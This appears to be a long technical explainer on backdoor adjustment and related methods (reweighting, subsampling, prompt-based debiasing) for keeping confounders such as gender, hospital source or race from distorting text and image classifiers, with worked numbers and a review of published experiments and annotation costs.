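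Suppose the log-odds of living in New York are 2 higher for men than for women. The group features can produce this difference with weights of 1/v and −1/v, whose squares add up to 2/v². Words could produce it too. If every man used the same 50 words and every woman used another 50, weights of 0.02 and −0.02 would be enough, and their squares add up to only 0.04. The penalty is lowest when the words and the group features share the difference in inverse proportion to these costs:

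| v | Cost if the group features carry the whole difference | Share they carry |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2% |
| 10 | 0.02 | 67% |
| 100 | 0.0002 | 99.5% |

Real words indicate gender less reliably, so the group features fit the data better than the words do and take a larger share of the weight even when v is 1. In the tweet data, when 90% of the New Yorkers in the training set were men, setting v to 10 brought the weights of words such as "bestie" and "makeup" closer to zero than the default did. The weights of words such as "brooklyn" and "dodgers" shrank only a little.

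All of this depends on the penalty. Without one, a larger v would lead to a proportionally smaller weight and identical predictions. Rescaling every feature to a common range before training would also cancel v. Decision trees only check whether a feature is above some threshold, so v makes no difference to them.

In their 2018 paper, Landeiro and Culotta give a procedure for choosing v:

1. Draw many pairs of subsets from the training data, one to train on and one to test on. In each subset, set the proportion of men who have the label to a value between 0.1 and 0.9, but keep the overall shares of men and of labels fixed.
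2. For each candidate v (by default 1, 10, 100 and 1,000), train on the first subset of each pair and record the F1 score on the second. F1 combines precision and recall in one number.
3. Choose the v with the highest value of mean(F1) − (1/λ) × standard deviation(F1).

The developer sets λ, which is 1 by default. Raising it gives more weight to average performance relative to consistency across shifts. On the tweets, the default led to v = 10, a high λ to v = 5, and a λ near zero to v = 50. The procedure treats all the simulated shifts as equally likely, including complete reversals. A developer who expects only small shifts should simulate small ones, because simulating large ones favours a high v.

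### Several attributes at once

With several attributes, z stands for a combination, such as a woman over 65. The classifier needs features for each attribute, and the average needs the share of each combination in the population. Landeiro and Culotta offer three ways to estimate these shares:

- **Count every combination.** This assumes nothing about how the attributes are related, but ten yes-or-no attributes have 1,024 combinations, and many of them may have few examples or none.
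- **Multiply the separate shares, P(z₁)P(z₂)…** This needs far less data, but it assumes that the attributes are unrelated in the population.
- **Multiply one factor for each pair of attributes, then rescale so that the shares add up to one.** Any two attributes can then be associated, but the method leaves out patterns that only appear when three or more are considered together.

The paper doesn't explain how to fit the pairwise factors. Setting each factor to the observed frequency of its pair would be a mistake, because every attribute would count more than once. With three unrelated attributes, for example, a group that makes up 80% of the population would receive a weight of 94%. Statisticians usually choose the factors so that the final distribution reproduces the observed pair frequencies.

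Assuming that the attributes are independent often does little harm. If each attribute adds a fixed amount to the predicted probability, the average prediction depends only on how common each attribute is, not on how they are related. This is only approximately true for logistic regression, which adds effects on the log-odds scale.

When Landeiro and Culotta adjusted for two attributes in Yelp reviews, they counted every combination but gave each attribute its own features in the classifier. This assumes that the log-odds for a combination are the sum of two separate effects. If a label were more common among older women than the separate effects of age and gender would predict, the model could not represent that, however accurate the shares were. A developer could add a feature for each combination, given enough examples of each.

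### Changing the training data instead

A developer can also remove the link between gender and label from the training data and train an ordinary classifier on the words alone. In the worked example, 340 men have the label and 160 don't, and 110 women have it and 390 don't.

Subsampling discards texts at random until all four groups are the same size, here 110 each. Reweighting keeps every text but gives it a weight of P(y)P(z)/P(y, z). The numerator is how common the text's combination of label and gender would be if the two were unrelated, and the denominator is how common it actually is. Each man with the label gets a weight of 0.66, and each man without it gets 1.72. For women, the weights are 2.05 and 0.71. After reweighting, 45% of each gender have the label, the same as in the whole population.

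| Method | Texts kept | Prediction with the word | Prediction without it | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adjustment | 1,000 | 0.62 | 0.28 | 0.34 |
| Backdoor adjustment | 1,000 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| Reweighting | 1,000 | 0.49 | 0.41 | 0.08 |
| Subsampling | 440 | 0.54 | 0.46 | 0.08 |

Subsampling raises both predictions because it changes the overall share of labelled texts from 45% to 50%. Reweighting comes close to backdoor adjustment but does not match it, because the two methods hold different things fixed. Backdoor adjustment keeps the label rate for each combination of word and gender. Reweighting keeps the rate at which people of a given gender and label use the word, and changes how many people of each gender have the label. Landeiro and Culotta simulate shifts by resampling people according to gender and label, so their tests fit the assumption behind reweighting better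 than the one behind their own method. (The weights 1/P(x | z) in the first section do reproduce the adjusted rates exactly, but a developer who uses them has to estimate how likely each text is.)

Subsampling discards 560 of the 1,000 texts here, and it discards more when the groups are more unequal or there are more attributes. In a set of film reviews where only 5% of the positive reviews were about horror films, subsampling left a small fraction of the training data. Reweighting keeps every text but depends heavily on the rarest group. By the usual formula for effective sample size, the weighted data are equivalent to about 780 equally weighted texts.

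Both approaches remain in use with large neural networks. Tan, Sheng and colleagues (2026) implement nineteen algorithms in *DeconDTN-Toolkit*, including backdoor adjustment, subsampling, and upsampling, which repeats examples from the smaller groups. They report that removing the link between confounder and label from the training data is still a strong baseline.

Landeiro and Culotta also compare their method with matching. They pair each New York man in the training data with a man drawn from Los Angeles, and do the same for women. They then train the classifier to tell the two members of each pair apart. Gender can't help because it is the same for both. This training only teaches the classifier to rank one text above another, so its scores are not probabilities.

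Their remaining baseline, "sum out", predicts label and gender jointly from the text and sums the probabilities over gender. They suggest that it performed poorly because it needs more data. But the sum of P(y, z | x) over z is P(y | x), the unadjusted prediction, so this method would leave the confounding in place with any amount of data.

### One pass with an average confounder

Averaging over two genders takes little computation, but averaging over a confounder with many possible values takes much more when each value requires a pass through a large network. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2020) faced this problem in *Visual Commonsense R-CNN*, where a model learns about objects in photographs. Their confounders are the other objects that may appear in the scene, represented by 80 categories. Like many later researchers, they put the average confounder into the model once and take the result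 as the adjusted prediction.

This shortcut makes two substitutions. The first replaces the ordinary average of the probabilities with a normalized weighted geometric mean (NWGM). To compute it, one raises each probability to the power P(z), multiplies the results together, does the same for every other possible label, and rescales so that the totals add up to one. Hu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Causal-LLaVA*, give the derivation. The last layer of most classifiers is a softmax, which makes the probability of a label proportional to exp(f(x, z)), where f is the label's score, or logit. The product over z is then

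Π_z exp(f(x, z))^P(z) = exp(Σ_z P(z) f(x, z))

so averaging the logits and applying the softmax once gives the NWGM.

The second substitution replaces the average logit with the logit at the average confounder, f(x, Σ_z P(z) z). The two are equal if f is linear in z. The method comes from research on dropout, which trains a network with randomly chosen units switched off. *An empirical analysis of dropout in piecewise linear networks* (2013) explains that one pass gives the exact geometric mean for a single-layer softmax but only approximates it in a deep network with non-linear units.

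Even an exact geometric mean is not the average in Pearl's formula. Suppose a text has a logit of 0 if the author is a woman and 4 if the author is a man, and the groups are equally large. The probabilities are 0.5 and 0.982, and their average is 0.741. The average logit is 2, which corresponds to a probability of 0.881. The error depends on how far apart the groups are:

| Logits for the two groups | True average | Shortcut | Error |
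|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | 0.616 | 0.622 | 0.007 |
| 0 and 2 | 0.690 | 0.731 | 0.041 |
| 0 and 4 | 0.741 | 0.881 | 0.140 |
| −2 and 2 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0 |

*A Theory of Local Learning* (2015) approximates the error as half the curvature of the logistic function at the average logit, multiplied by the variance of the logits. For logits of 0 and 4, the estimated error is 0.16. The variance is large when the attribute strongly influences the prediction, so the shortcut tends to be least accurate when adjustment matters most.

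For a yes-or-no label, if gender adds a constant to the logit, the shortcut still ranks texts correctly, because the true average and the shortcut both rise with the score from the words. But it can lead to wrong decisions: with a threshold of 0.8, the text above would get a positive decision from the shortcut but not from the true average.

The average confounder is the same for every input, so adding it to the logits, as *Causal Debiasing for Visual Commonsense Reasoning* (2025) does, shifts every input's logits by the same amount. Hu, Wang and colleagues avoid this by letting the average depend on the input, which they say keeps it from collapsing to a static vector. But this brings back the kind of weighting, P(z | x), that backdoor adjustment is supposed to remove.

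### The shortcut in a recommender system

*Deconfounded Recommendation for Alleviating Bias Amplification* (Wang, Feng and colleagues, 2021) uses the shortcut in a system called DecRS. The confounder is the share of a user's viewing or buying history that falls in each item category. Although this is not a sensitive attribute, it creates a similar problem. Someone whose past films were 70% action may get recommendations that are 90% action, including poor action films.

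An exact adjustment would average over every possible history, but there are infinitely many. DecRS instead computes one average history from the training data, weighting each user's history by that user's share of all clicks. It then combines this average with each user's own features and scores each item in a single pass. This approximation is exact if the scoring function is linear in the history. Wang, Feng and colleagues argue that the error is small for common non-linear functions when most histories are close to the average.

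DecRS also uses the average history during training, whereas Landeiro and Culotta train on each person's actual gender, so their group features can account for the difference between men and women. The average history is the same for every user and can't account for differences between them, so it is less clear that any improvement from DecRS comes from the adjustment.

The system gives the adjusted score more weight for users whose mix of categories has changed more over time. It measures this change by comparing the earlier and later parts of a user's history, then scales the measure to lie between 0 and 1. The weight on the adjusted score is the scaled measure raised to a power α, and the rest of the weight goes to the score from an ordinary recommender. The best values of α were between 0.2 and 0.4, which increase the weight on the adjusted score. With α at 0.3, a user whose scaled change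 is only 0.1 gets half of the score from the adjusted model.

Wang, Feng and colleagues tested DecRS on films and books, using two underlying recommenders. The share of users' later choices that appeared in the top 20 recommendations rose by 6% to 9% in relative terms, and by 12% to 23% for the users whose tastes had changed most.

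## How well does adjustment work when the attribute is recorded?

Backdoor adjustment has worked best with simple text classifiers, in tests where the link between attribute and label reversed between training and testing. In the original experiments, it raised accuracy by about 20 percentage points when the link reversed and lowered it by about two points when the link stayed the same. Results were less favourable in later tests on clinical notes and with fine-tuned neural networks, and in some the adjusted classifier did worse than an ordinary one.

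### Creating a shift by sampling

Real datasets rarely contain a confounding shift of known size, so Landeiro and Culotta created shifts by sampling, as they did when choosing v. In the tweet data, they set the share of men who live in New York to one value in the training set and another in the test set. They kept the overall shares of men and of New Yorkers the same and did not change any labels.

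Their 2018 paper illustrates the procedure with 100 users, 25 for each combination of gender and city. Suppose that 30% of the men in the training set should be New Yorkers, and 90% of the men in the test set. Leaving out users at random until the shares are right gives roughly these numbers:

| | Original users | Training set | Test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men in New York | 25 | 11 | 25 |
| Men in Los Angeles | 25 | 25 | 3 |
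| Women in New York | 25 | 25 | 3 |
| Women in Los Angeles | 25 | 11 | 25 |

When both genders and both cities are equally common, the correlation between being a man and living in New York is 2b − 1, where b is the share of men who live there. In this example, the correlation is −0.4 in training and 0.8 in testing, a difference of 1.2. Landeiro and Culotta varied b between 0.1 and 0.9 in both sets, so the difference could be as large as 1.6. For each pair of values, they drew five training and test sets and averaged the accuracy.

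### Tweets and film reviews

These experiments used logistic regression on word lists, an older approach to text classification. The tweet dataset had 6,000 users, divided equally among the four combinations. Gender came from matching users' first names to common names in US census data, so even this "recorded" attribute contains some errors, which tend to weaken the adjustment.

As the difference in correlation grew, the accuracy of ordinary logistic regression fell from 85% to 60%. Where it fell to 60%, strong adjustment (v = 10) was 81% accurate. For differences of 0.6 or more, Landeiro and Culotta report that strong adjustment was more accurate than adjustment with the default v = 1 by about 15 points, ordinary logistic regression or matching by about 20 points, and "sum out" by up to 30 points. When the correlation did not change, strong adjustment was about two points less accurate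 than the best alternative.

If the only possibilities were no shift and a shift large enough to produce the 20-point gain, strong adjustment would improve accuracy on average whenever the chance of the large shift was above one in eleven.

Subsampling did as well as strong adjustment under large shifts, even though it discards a lot of data. When 90% of the men in the training set are New Yorkers, the two smallest groups each make up 5% of the users, so a balanced subsample keeps only a fifth of all users. Strong adjustment did better when the shift was small.

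The adjustment also changed which city some words pointed to. Landeiro and Culotta counted the words that pointed to one city in the full training data but to the other city among men and among women separately. This is Simpson's paradox, as in the drug trial described earlier. As the link between gender and city became stronger, the share of such words rose quickly for the other methods but stayed roughly constant for strong adjustment. Adjustment therefore helped partly by correcting words that confounding had linked to the wrong city, as well as by shrinking the weights of gendered words.

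The second dataset contained 50,000 film reviews. The task was to tell positive reviews from negative ones, and the confounder was whether the film was horror. Both versions of backdoor adjustment were again the most robust, but there was less to gain, because horror films made up only about 18% of the data and confounding affected few predictions. Subsampling was about ten points less accurate than the other methods because it kept so few reviews.

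Landeiro and Culotta compared strong adjustment with ordinary logistic regression at 32 levels of shift across the two datasets. Strong adjustment was significantly better at 19 of them and significantly worse at 8. The 8 worse results were mostly at levels where training and test data were similar.

### Shifts that nobody injected

Sampling can produce larger shifts than a developer is likely to meet, so the same researchers also looked for datasets in which the shift occurred naturally. In one, the task is to tell Liberal from Conservative members of the Canadian Parliament by their speeches. The confounder is whether the speaker's party is in government, since governing and opposition parties talk differently. The Liberals governed during the 36th Parliament and the Conservatives during the 39th, so the link between party and being in government is completely reversed when a classifier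 trained on the first is used on the second.

This is a hard case for adjustment because positivity fails. The 36th Parliament has no Liberals in opposition and no Conservatives in government, so the classifier has to extrapolate to both. Landeiro and Culotta added members of the 39th Parliament to the training data a few at a time and measured accuracy on other members of the 39th. With five new members, subsampling beat the other methods by 5 to 15 points. Subsampling requires all four combinations of party and position to be the same size, and five new members can include at most two from the rarer new combination, so it must have trained on at most eight speakers.

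Strong adjustment overtook subsampling once the training data included 58 new members, and finished about one point ahead. Ordinary logistic regression improved much more slowly but ended level with subsampling. Landeiro and Culotta conclude that throwing away most of the older data may be best after a sudden, extreme reversal, but that adjustment becomes the better choice once a modest number of new examples is available.

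The other natural experiment used 977,000 tweets by 520 members of the US Congress. The label was the member's party, and the confounder was whether a tweet was about healthcare. Landeiro and Culotta trained on four-week periods from late 2013 and tested on four-week periods between January 2014 and August 2016, using different members for training and testing. The correlation between party and topic changed by between −0.1 and 0.4, at most a quarter of the largest shift they had introduced into the Twitter data.

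Even so, the F1 score of ordinary logistic regression fell from 0.785 with no shift to 0.64 with a shift of 0.4. Strong adjustment scored about the same with no shift and about 0.08 higher with a shift of 0.4, but its score still fell by roughly half as much as the ordinary classifier's. Some of that drop may have nothing to do with the confounder, because political vocabulary also changes over two and a half years, and adjusting for topic would not correct for that.

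### When adjusting for gender lowers accuracy

In another experiment, Landeiro and Culotta adjusted for two attributes at once in Yelp reviews. The task was again to tell positive reviews from negative ones. They left v at its default of 1 and injected a separate shift for each attribute.

The first pair of attributes was the location of the business (Scotland or Wisconsin) and whether it sold food. Adjustment improved the F1 score by up to 15% in relative terms and never reduced it by more than 2%. The second pair replaced location with the reviewer's gender. Adjusting for the type of business again helped, by up to 20%, but when the link between gender and sentiment shifted, the adjusted classifier did slightly worse than the ordinary one.

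The reason is that the reviews barely reveal the reviewer's gender. A classifier that Landeiro and Culotta trained to predict gender from a review had an F1 score of only 0.64, where tossing a coin would give 0.5 on evenly split data. The tweets were much more personal. The algebra of linear regression shows why this matters. Suppose the label depends on both the text and the confounder, and the confounder is itself related to the text:

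y = β₀ + β₁x + β₂z + error

z = δ₀ + δ₁x + error

Substituting the second equation into the first gives x a coefficient of β₁ + β₂δ₁. Leaving z out of the model therefore misstates the effect of x by β₂δ₁, which is called omitted-variable bias. Here β₂ measures the confounder's association with the label, and δ₁ measures its association with the text. In the worked example, β₂ was 0.4 and δ₁ was 0.6, so adjustment removed a bias of 0.24.

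In the Yelp experiment, the sampling made β₂ large, but δ₁ stayed close to zero, so there was almost no bias to remove. The formula itself does no harm when text and gender are independent, so the loss must come from fitting the classifier. Landeiro and Culotta think the gender features caused overfitting, because they predicted the label in the training data only because of the injected correlation.

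They propose two remedies but tested neither. A developer could use knowledge of the subject to adjust only for attributes that substantially influence the text, or could estimate how well the text predicts each attribute and set v accordingly. The second is easy to try when the attribute is recorded, since it only requires training one more classifier. An attribute that the text clearly reveals may still need no adjustment if it is only weakly related to the label and likely to remain so.

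Only two of the six datasets in the 2018 paper involve a sensitive attribute, and in both it is gender. Adjusting for gender helped a lot in one and hurt slightly in the other.

### Clinical notes from two hospitals

Ding and colleagues tested the method in 2023 on the task of finding mentions of past or current drug abuse in notes about patients' social history. The confounder was the source of the note, not a demographic attribute. Of the notes, 2,528 came from chronic pain patients at the University of Washington and 1,877 from intensive-care patients in a database called MIMIC-III. Drug abuse appeared in 41.1% of the Washington notes and 19.8% of the MIMIC notes, probably because the two collections chose patients differently.

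They measured the link between source and label by α, the rate of positive notes in MIMIC divided by the rate in Washington. In training the rates were 20% and 50%, so α was 0.4. They then built test sets with α from close to zero up to nearly 10, for 1,287 settings, and repeated each five times. They measured performance by the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC), which is 1 when a classifier ranks every positive note above every negative one.

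| Shift in the test set | Word lists | Sentence-BERT |
|---|---|---|
| Positive notes more concentrated in Washington than in training (α below 0.4) | Adjustment loses 0.01–0.02 | Adjustment loses 0.01–0.02 |
| Positive notes much more common in MIMIC (high α) | Adjustment gains 0.02–0.04 | Adjustment gains 0.04–0.06 |

The direction matters because an ordinary classifier learns to use the style of a Washington note as evidence of drug abuse. If positive notes become even more concentrated in Washington, that evidence becomes more reliable, and adjustment reduces performance by removing it. If positive notes move to MIMIC, so that the association weakens or reverses, the same evidence is misleading and adjustment protects against it.

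The Twitter results look symmetrical because of how the experiment defined a shift. The correlation between gender and city was never stronger than 0.8 in either direction, so it could only shift by more than 0.8 if it changed sign. The most extreme shifts on both sides of the graph were therefore all changes of sign.

Sentence-BERT performed best when training and test data matched, but it was more sensitive to shift than the word lists, with or without adjustment. This may be because Sentence-BERT spreads information about the source over many numbers that also carry the meaning of the note. In a word list, a word typical of one hospital has its own weight, which the penalty can shrink separately.

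Ding and colleagues suggest, but did not test, applying the same method to patients' ethnicity so that a classifier does not use dialect as a cue for an unrelated outcome.

### Fine-tuned neural networks

The DeconDTN toolkit, which the same research group published in 2026, extends these tests to BERT, a 2018 language model that developers fine-tune for each task. Tan and colleagues trained every classifier on data in which positive labels were four times as common in one group as in the other, then tested it on data with the ratio reversed. They report worst-group accuracy, the classifier's accuracy in the group where it does worst.

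They left backdoor adjustment out of their main comparison because it is not meant for networks trained end to end and performed poorly. An appendix gives its scores on five datasets, shown here beside those for ordinary training and subsampling:

| Task | Confounder | Ordinary training | Backdoor adjustment | Subsampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug abuse in clinical notes | Hospital source | 0.83 | 0.52 | 0.87 |
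| Hate speech | Source of the text | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.61 |
| Death in hospital | Patient's sex | 0.28 | 0.39 | 0.51 |
| Toxic comments | Whether the comment mentions Black identity | 0.51 | 0.38 | 0.72 |
| Logical relation between sentences | Fiction or another genre | 0.36 | 0.33 | 0.63 |

Adjustment did worse than ordinary training on three of the five and worse than subsampling on all of them. The first row uses the same collection of notes on which Ding and colleagues had found a benefit with logistic regression. Sex is the only attribute of a person in the table, and adjusting for it raised worst-group accuracy by 11 points, but to a level that was still below a coin toss. (The confounder for toxic comments is a property of the comment, so it does not identify the race of the person who wrote it.)

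The comparison is somewhat uneven because Tan and colleagues used the best of 16 random settings for each of the other methods but ran backdoor adjustment with default settings. Tuning does not explain the ordinary classifier's lead, however, because in another test with default settings that classifier scored 0.85 on the clinical notes and 0.58 on the toxic comments. Backdoor adjustment might still improve if it were tuned too.

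A likely reason for the poor results is that the extra group features affect logistic regression and BERT differently. In logistic regression, the penalty on weights favors using these features instead of words that indicate the group. A fine-tuned network builds its own features from the text and can keep using those that reveal the source, even when the source is a separate input.

The newer methods in the toolkit also gave only small gains over ordinary training, and the gains varied between datasets. Many of these methods try to remove all information about the confounder from the network's internal features. Subsampling had the highest average on the three datasets with different sources of text and on the three with other attributes, but at a ratio of four to one it discards about 60% of the training data. LISA, which trains on blends of two examples that share a label or a group but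 not both, was the most successful of the more complex methods.

The size of a shift predicted accuracy after the shift much better than accuracy on data like the training data did, which was not a reliable predictor. On the three datasets with different sources, worst-group accuracy changed almost linearly with the logarithm of α (R² between 0.86 and 0.97). Tan and colleagues therefore recommend simulating shifts before deployment, and then monitoring α to estimate performance in use. Monitoring α requires both the label and the attribute for at least a sample of new cases. They also suggest exploring backdoor adjustment if a classifier turns out to be sensitive to shifts, but their own scores support this only weakly for networks of this kind.

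### Subtracting the confounder from a prompt

Sheng, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *When Prompts Interact*, take a different approach. They leave the language model unchanged and train a soft prompt, a sequence of numerical vectors that the model receives before the text. Their method, HyPA, has three steps:

1. Train a soft prompt for the task, such as detecting toxic comments.
2. Starting from that prompt, train a change that makes the model predict the confounder. This step uses a linear approximation of the model, which helps to keep the confounder separate from the task.
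3. Add a multiple of this change to the task prompt, with the size chosen on validation data so as to counteract the confounder.

HyPA needs the attribute in training, as backdoor adjustment does, but not at prediction time. Sheng and colleagues tested it on five datasets with GPT-2, a small model from 2019, and compared it with a simpler version without the linear approximation. In the training data, positive labels were five times as common in one group as in the other, and the most severe test reversed this ratio.

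On toxic comments, HyPA raised the AUPRC in that test from 0.534 to 0.788 for one direction of shift and from 0.706 to 0.751 for the other. The gains were smaller on average for predicting deaths in hospital with the patient's sex as the confounder, where the AUPRC rose from 0.413 to 0.443 and from 0.451 to 0.509. A version that used the linear approximation for both prompts did better on this task, at 0.511 and 0.518, but had a lower average over all the shifts.

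HyPA also produced smaller differences between groups in true-positive and false-positive rates than either of the other versions, so it came closer to equalized odds. Its advantage over the simpler version disappeared with the largest model tested, Qwen3-8B, where both averaged about 0.91 on two of the datasets.

Sheng and colleagues report that HyPA outperformed five established methods on nearly all the datasets. Those five methods did not include backdoor adjustment or plain subsampling, the strongest method in the toolkit. The toolkit scores are still the most direct evidence on how adjustment compares with newer methods, but they come from one set of experiments with one small model and one direction of shift.

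### Fairness as the treatment in deepfake detection

The studies so far treat the attribute or the source as the confounder and the input as the cause. Cheng, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Fair Deepfake Detectors Can Generalize*, instead use the backdoor formula to study whether making a deepfake detector fairer also makes it better at detecting kinds of forgery absent from its training data. In their causal graph, fairness (F) is the treatment and performance on new kinds of forgery (A) is the outcome. The confounders are the distribution of demographic groups in the data (D) and the capacity of the model (M).

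The effect they estimate is

Σ_d,m [P(A | F = 1, d, m) − P(A | F = 0, d, m)] P(d, m)

They divided the data into six strata by gender (male or female) and race (white, Black or Asian), and used two network architectures, Xception and the more capable EfficientNet. For F = 0 they trained each detector in the ordinary way. For F = 1 they gave images from over-represented groups less weight. The weighted average of the differences was 2.35 percentage points of AUC, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.86 to 2.80. (AUC is the probability that a detector gives a random fake image a higher score than a random real one.)

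This is good evidence that reweighting helped these two detectors, but weaker evidence that fairness was the reason. Cheng and colleagues chose the training method themselves, so there was little confounding for the adjustment formula to remove. Reweighting may also improve performance on new forgeries in ways that don't depend on fairness, for instance by making the detector learn from a wider variety of faces. They would have to rule out such explanations to attribute the gain to fairness.

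Cheng and colleagues then built a detector called DAID, which uses demographic labels to reweight the training images, standardize the network's features within each demographic group, and train the network to represent images with the same real-or-fake label similarly, whichever group the face belongs to. They report that DAID outperformed several leading detectors in both fairness and generalization on three standard benchmarks, DFDC, DFD and Celeb-DF. DAID does not average its predictions over gender or race, so these results do not test the classifier described in the previous section.

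The weights in DAID also have a flaw. Each image receives the weight

w = 1 / [P(gender) × P(race)]

which is meant to give every subgroup about the same influence on training. This works only if gender and race are independent in the data. Suppose, for simplicity, that a dataset has two races and the following composition:

| Group | Share of images | Weight in DAID | Influence after weighting | Weight needed for equal influence |
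|---|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 40% | 4 | 40% | 2.5 |
| White women | 10% | 4 | 10% | 10 |
| Black men | 10% | 4 | 10% | 10 |
| Black women | 40% | 4 | 40% | 2.5 |

Half of the images show men and half show white people, so every image gets a weight of 1/(0.5 × 0.5) = 4. These equal weights change nothing, so white men still have four times as much influence as white women. To balance the groups, a developer has to use the share of each combination, as in the last column. Those weights can be very large when a combination is rare.

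### Testing X-ray classifiers with generated images

Averaging over a recorded attribute can also serve as a test for a finished classifier. Ibrahim, Warr and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Marginalisation*, do this for classifiers that look for fluid around the lungs in chest X-rays. Such a classifier receives only the image, so there is no sex or age input to switch. They use an image generator to estimate what the same patient's X-ray would look like if the patient were of a different sex or age, and then average the classifier's predictions over the generated images:

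p̄ = Σ_a g(x(a)) q(a)

Here g is the classifier, x(a) is the image generated for attributes a, and q(a) is the weight of that combination of attributes. Each patient has 16 generated images, one for each combination of two sexes and eight ages from 20 to 90, all weighted equally.

The sum looks like backdoor adjustment but removes more than backdoor adjustment would, because the image changes along with the attribute. The test score also changes with the attribute in Wang, Sridhar and Blei's affirmative-action predictor.

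To check whether the test detects bias, Ibrahim and colleagues made classifiers with known amounts of it. In some, they raised the scores of female patients by a fixed amount. For others, they linked disease to sex by removing 80%, 90% or 95% of the men with the disease and of the healthy women from the training data, or created a similar link between disease and age. The bias increased in nine steps. On the CheXpert dataset, the ordinary loss rose at an average of 6.33 of the nine steps over three runs. The loss of the averaged prediction rose at 8.33, and the average loss over the generated images rose at 8.66.

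Another of their measures is the share of decisions that change when the classifier is given a generated image instead of the real one. This measure doesn't require diagnoses. In a test on X-rays from a different hospital, the share was 14.3% for the classifier without added bias, 15.8% for the one trained without 95% of the men with the disease and 95% of the healthy women, and 17.4% for the one with the strongest age bias.

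The measure can therefore rank classifiers, but its absolute level is hard to interpret. The 14.3% may come from a real dependence on sex and age that the ordinary classifier had learned, or from errors in the generated images. Ibrahim and colleagues acknowledge that their results depend on how realistic the generator is and on whether its causal assumptions are right, and they recommend using the test alongside conventional evaluation on data from other hospitals.

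## What does it take to annotate sensitive attributes?

Training a classifier with backdoor adjustment requires the label and the value of every adjusted attribute for each training example. Landeiro and Culotta themselves call this requirement "burdensome" in their 2017 paper. A developer may want to control for income, age, gender and ethnicity, but few datasets record these attributes, and annotators find them hard to judge.

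### The number of judgements

Suppose a developer has 10,000 records and wants to adjust for four yes-or-no attributes. If three annotators judge every attribute of every record, they make 10,000 × 4 × 3 = 120,000 judgements. At 15 seconds each, that is 500 hours of work. Labelling the outcome alone would take the same annotators 30,000 judgements, so adding the attributes makes the job five times as large.

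Using one annotator would be cheaper but much less accurate. If an annotator gets each attribute wrong 10% of the time, all four are right for only 66% of records (0.9⁴). If three annotators make independent errors, their majority vote is wrong 2.8% of the time, and all four attributes are right for 89% of records. Errors are unlikely to be fully independent, though. All three annotators may make the same mistake on a misleading photograph, and voting would not correct it.

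The developer can get the same majority decisions from fewer judgements by using the third annotator only when the first two disagree. With a 10% error rate, the first two disagree 18% of the time, so the total falls from 120,000 to about 87,000.

### Empty cells

Four yes-or-no attributes divide the records into 16 strata, where a stratum is a group of people who share the same combination of values. A yes-or-no label splits these into 32 cells. That leaves about 312 records per cell on average, but the average hides how small the rarest cells are. The next table assumes that the attributes are unrelated, that each has a common and a rare value, and that 20% of people in every stratum have the label:

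| Share of people with the rare value of each attribute | Expected people in the rarest stratum | Expected people there with the label | Chance that nobody there has the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 625 | 125 | almost none |
| 20% | 16 | 3.2 | 4% |
| 10% | 1 | 0.2 | 82% |
| 5% | 0.06 | 0.01 | 99% |

If each rare value has a 10% share, about two of the 32 cells will be empty on average. The developer would need 1.5 million records to expect 30 labelled people in the rarest stratum, and three annotators would have to make 18 million judgements about those records.

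The classifier has to extrapolate to empty cells, but this has little effect on the adjusted predictions because the adjustment formula weights each stratum by its share of the population. In the 10% case, people with at least three of the four rare values make up 0.37% of the population. Even if the classifier's rates for all of them were completely wrong, no adjusted prediction would change by more than 0.0037. Empty cells are a bigger problem for subsampling, because a single one leaves it with no data at all. The developer also cannot check how well the classifier works for people in the rarest strata.

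### Where the values come from

| Source | What the value measures | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Self-report | The category a person chooses from the options on a form | Some people decline to answer |
| Administrative records | Whatever somebody entered at the time, usually for another purpose | One column may mix several methods |
| Annotators' perception | How a stranger classifies the person | It depends on what the annotator can see |
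| Names or images | Which group a name or face most resembles | It misclassifies people who are unusual for their group |

People who decline to disclose a sensitive attribute often have a reason. *Towards Fairness with Limited Demographics via Disentangled Learning* (Wang, Wu and colleagues) gives the example of patients who withhold their race because they fear bias or have met discrimination in health care before. Suppose 20% of patients belong to a minority, and 40% of them decline, compared with 10% of everyone else. The minority then makes up only 14% of the patients who answer, so a developer who estimated P(z) from the answers would give this group too little weight. Population figures can correct the weight, but they don't show whether the patients who declined differ from those who answered.

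Asking about more sensitive attributes leaves fewer people with complete answers. If 90% of people answer each of four questions and their refusals are independent, only 66% answer all four. The real figure is probably higher, since someone who refuses one sensitive question is more likely to refuse another.

Some people disclose their sensitive attributes publicly. Landeiro and Culotta mention researchers who built training data on ethnicity by searching for social-media users who stated theirs in their profiles. This takes little work, but people who state their ethnicity may also write about it more often than others, so a classifier trained on their posts could overestimate how much ethnicity shows in ordinary text.

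Administrative records, such as American mortgage applications, can combine self-report and perception in the same column. According to *§ 1002.13 Information for monitoring purposes*, part of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's Regulation B on discrimination in lending, a lender must ask applicants for their ethnicity, race and sex when they want to buy or refinance their main home. If an applicant declines, the lender notes the refusal and, as far as possible, fills in the answers from the applicant's appearance or surname. The rule treats a video application like a meeting in person, but if an applicant leaves the questions blank on a posted form, the lender need not ask again. Whether the column holds a self-report, a guess or nothing can therefore depend on how somebody applied. A developer who drops the note about the refusal can no longer separate the guesses from the self-reports.

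Sensitive attributes can also have many categories. The mortgage rule's basic version lists five races, and applicants may choose more than one, which allows 31 combinations. Ethnicity (Hispanic or Latino, or not) is a separate question, which doubles the number of strata to 62. Adjusting for sex or age as well would increase it further.

In American homelessness services, by contrast, staff must ask every client about race and never record it from observation, even if they think they can tell. The Institute for Community Alliances' *Data Collection* explains this rule, which is part of the US housing department's (HUD) standards. Since October 2023, these standards have also combined race and ethnicity in one question. A developer who merged mortgage records with homelessness records would be combining answers to different questions, including some answers that the people concerned never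 gave.

### Perceived and self-identified race

Self-identified race is the category a person chooses for themselves, and perceived race is the category someone else puts them in. Neither is always the accurate measure, and which one a developer needs depends on how the attribute creates the confounding. If loan officers treat applicants differently according to how they look, the outcome depends on perceived race. The dialect people write in probably depends more on the community they grew up in, and self-identified race is likely to be a better guide to that.

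In the same dataset, perceived race may influence the label while upbringing influences the text, and one column cannot fully represent both.

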